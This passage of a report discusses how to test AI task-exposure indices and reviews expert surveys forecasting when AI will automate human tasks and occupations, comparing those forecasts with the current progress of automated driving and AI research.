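However, employment is a poor test of whether ratings identify tasks AI can do. If AI makes tax returns cheaper to prepare, people may buy more advice from tax preparers, so the number of tax preparers could rise or fall. Workers' use of AI for a task is a more direct test. Henseke and colleagues compared their index with workers' reports of using AI and with records of AI assistant use, and concluded that the index adds some information to existing ones. But their raters were models released between 2024 and 2026, which may have learned from their training text where people were already using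 AI at work. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink leave a comparison of their index with observed adoption to later work.

### Expert forecasts with dates

Exposure indices rank tasks but don't include dates for when AI will do them. Surveys of AI researchers give dates, mostly for whole occupations or shares of all tasks, and Epoch AI describes two such surveys.

In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed 203 people at machine learning conferences. The respondents thought that AI could already automate about 20% of human tasks and that the share would reach about 60% in ten years. Individual ten-year estimates ranged from 10% to 100%, perhaps partly because the survey did not define "automatable".

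That forecast is for 2028, and it looks too high if physical tasks count. Since 43.9% of O*NET tasks fail the RL index's physical gate, reaching 60% would require AI to do every digital task and some physical ones. This comparison is rough because O*NET counts a task that takes an hour a year the same as one that takes all day.

Stein-Perlman and colleagues surveyed 738 authors of machine learning papers in 2022. The median respondent expected machines to be able to do every task of a truck driver or a retail salesperson within about ten years, but expected it to take 80 years before they could do every task of the last remaining occupation. Respondents' suggestions for that occupation included nurse, therapist, politician, chief executive, philosopher and AI researcher.

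None of these dates has arrived yet, but their order already looks doubtful. Automated driving has improved slowly, while Anthropic says Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research. Still, the last few tasks in AI research may take longer to automate than the last few in truck driving.
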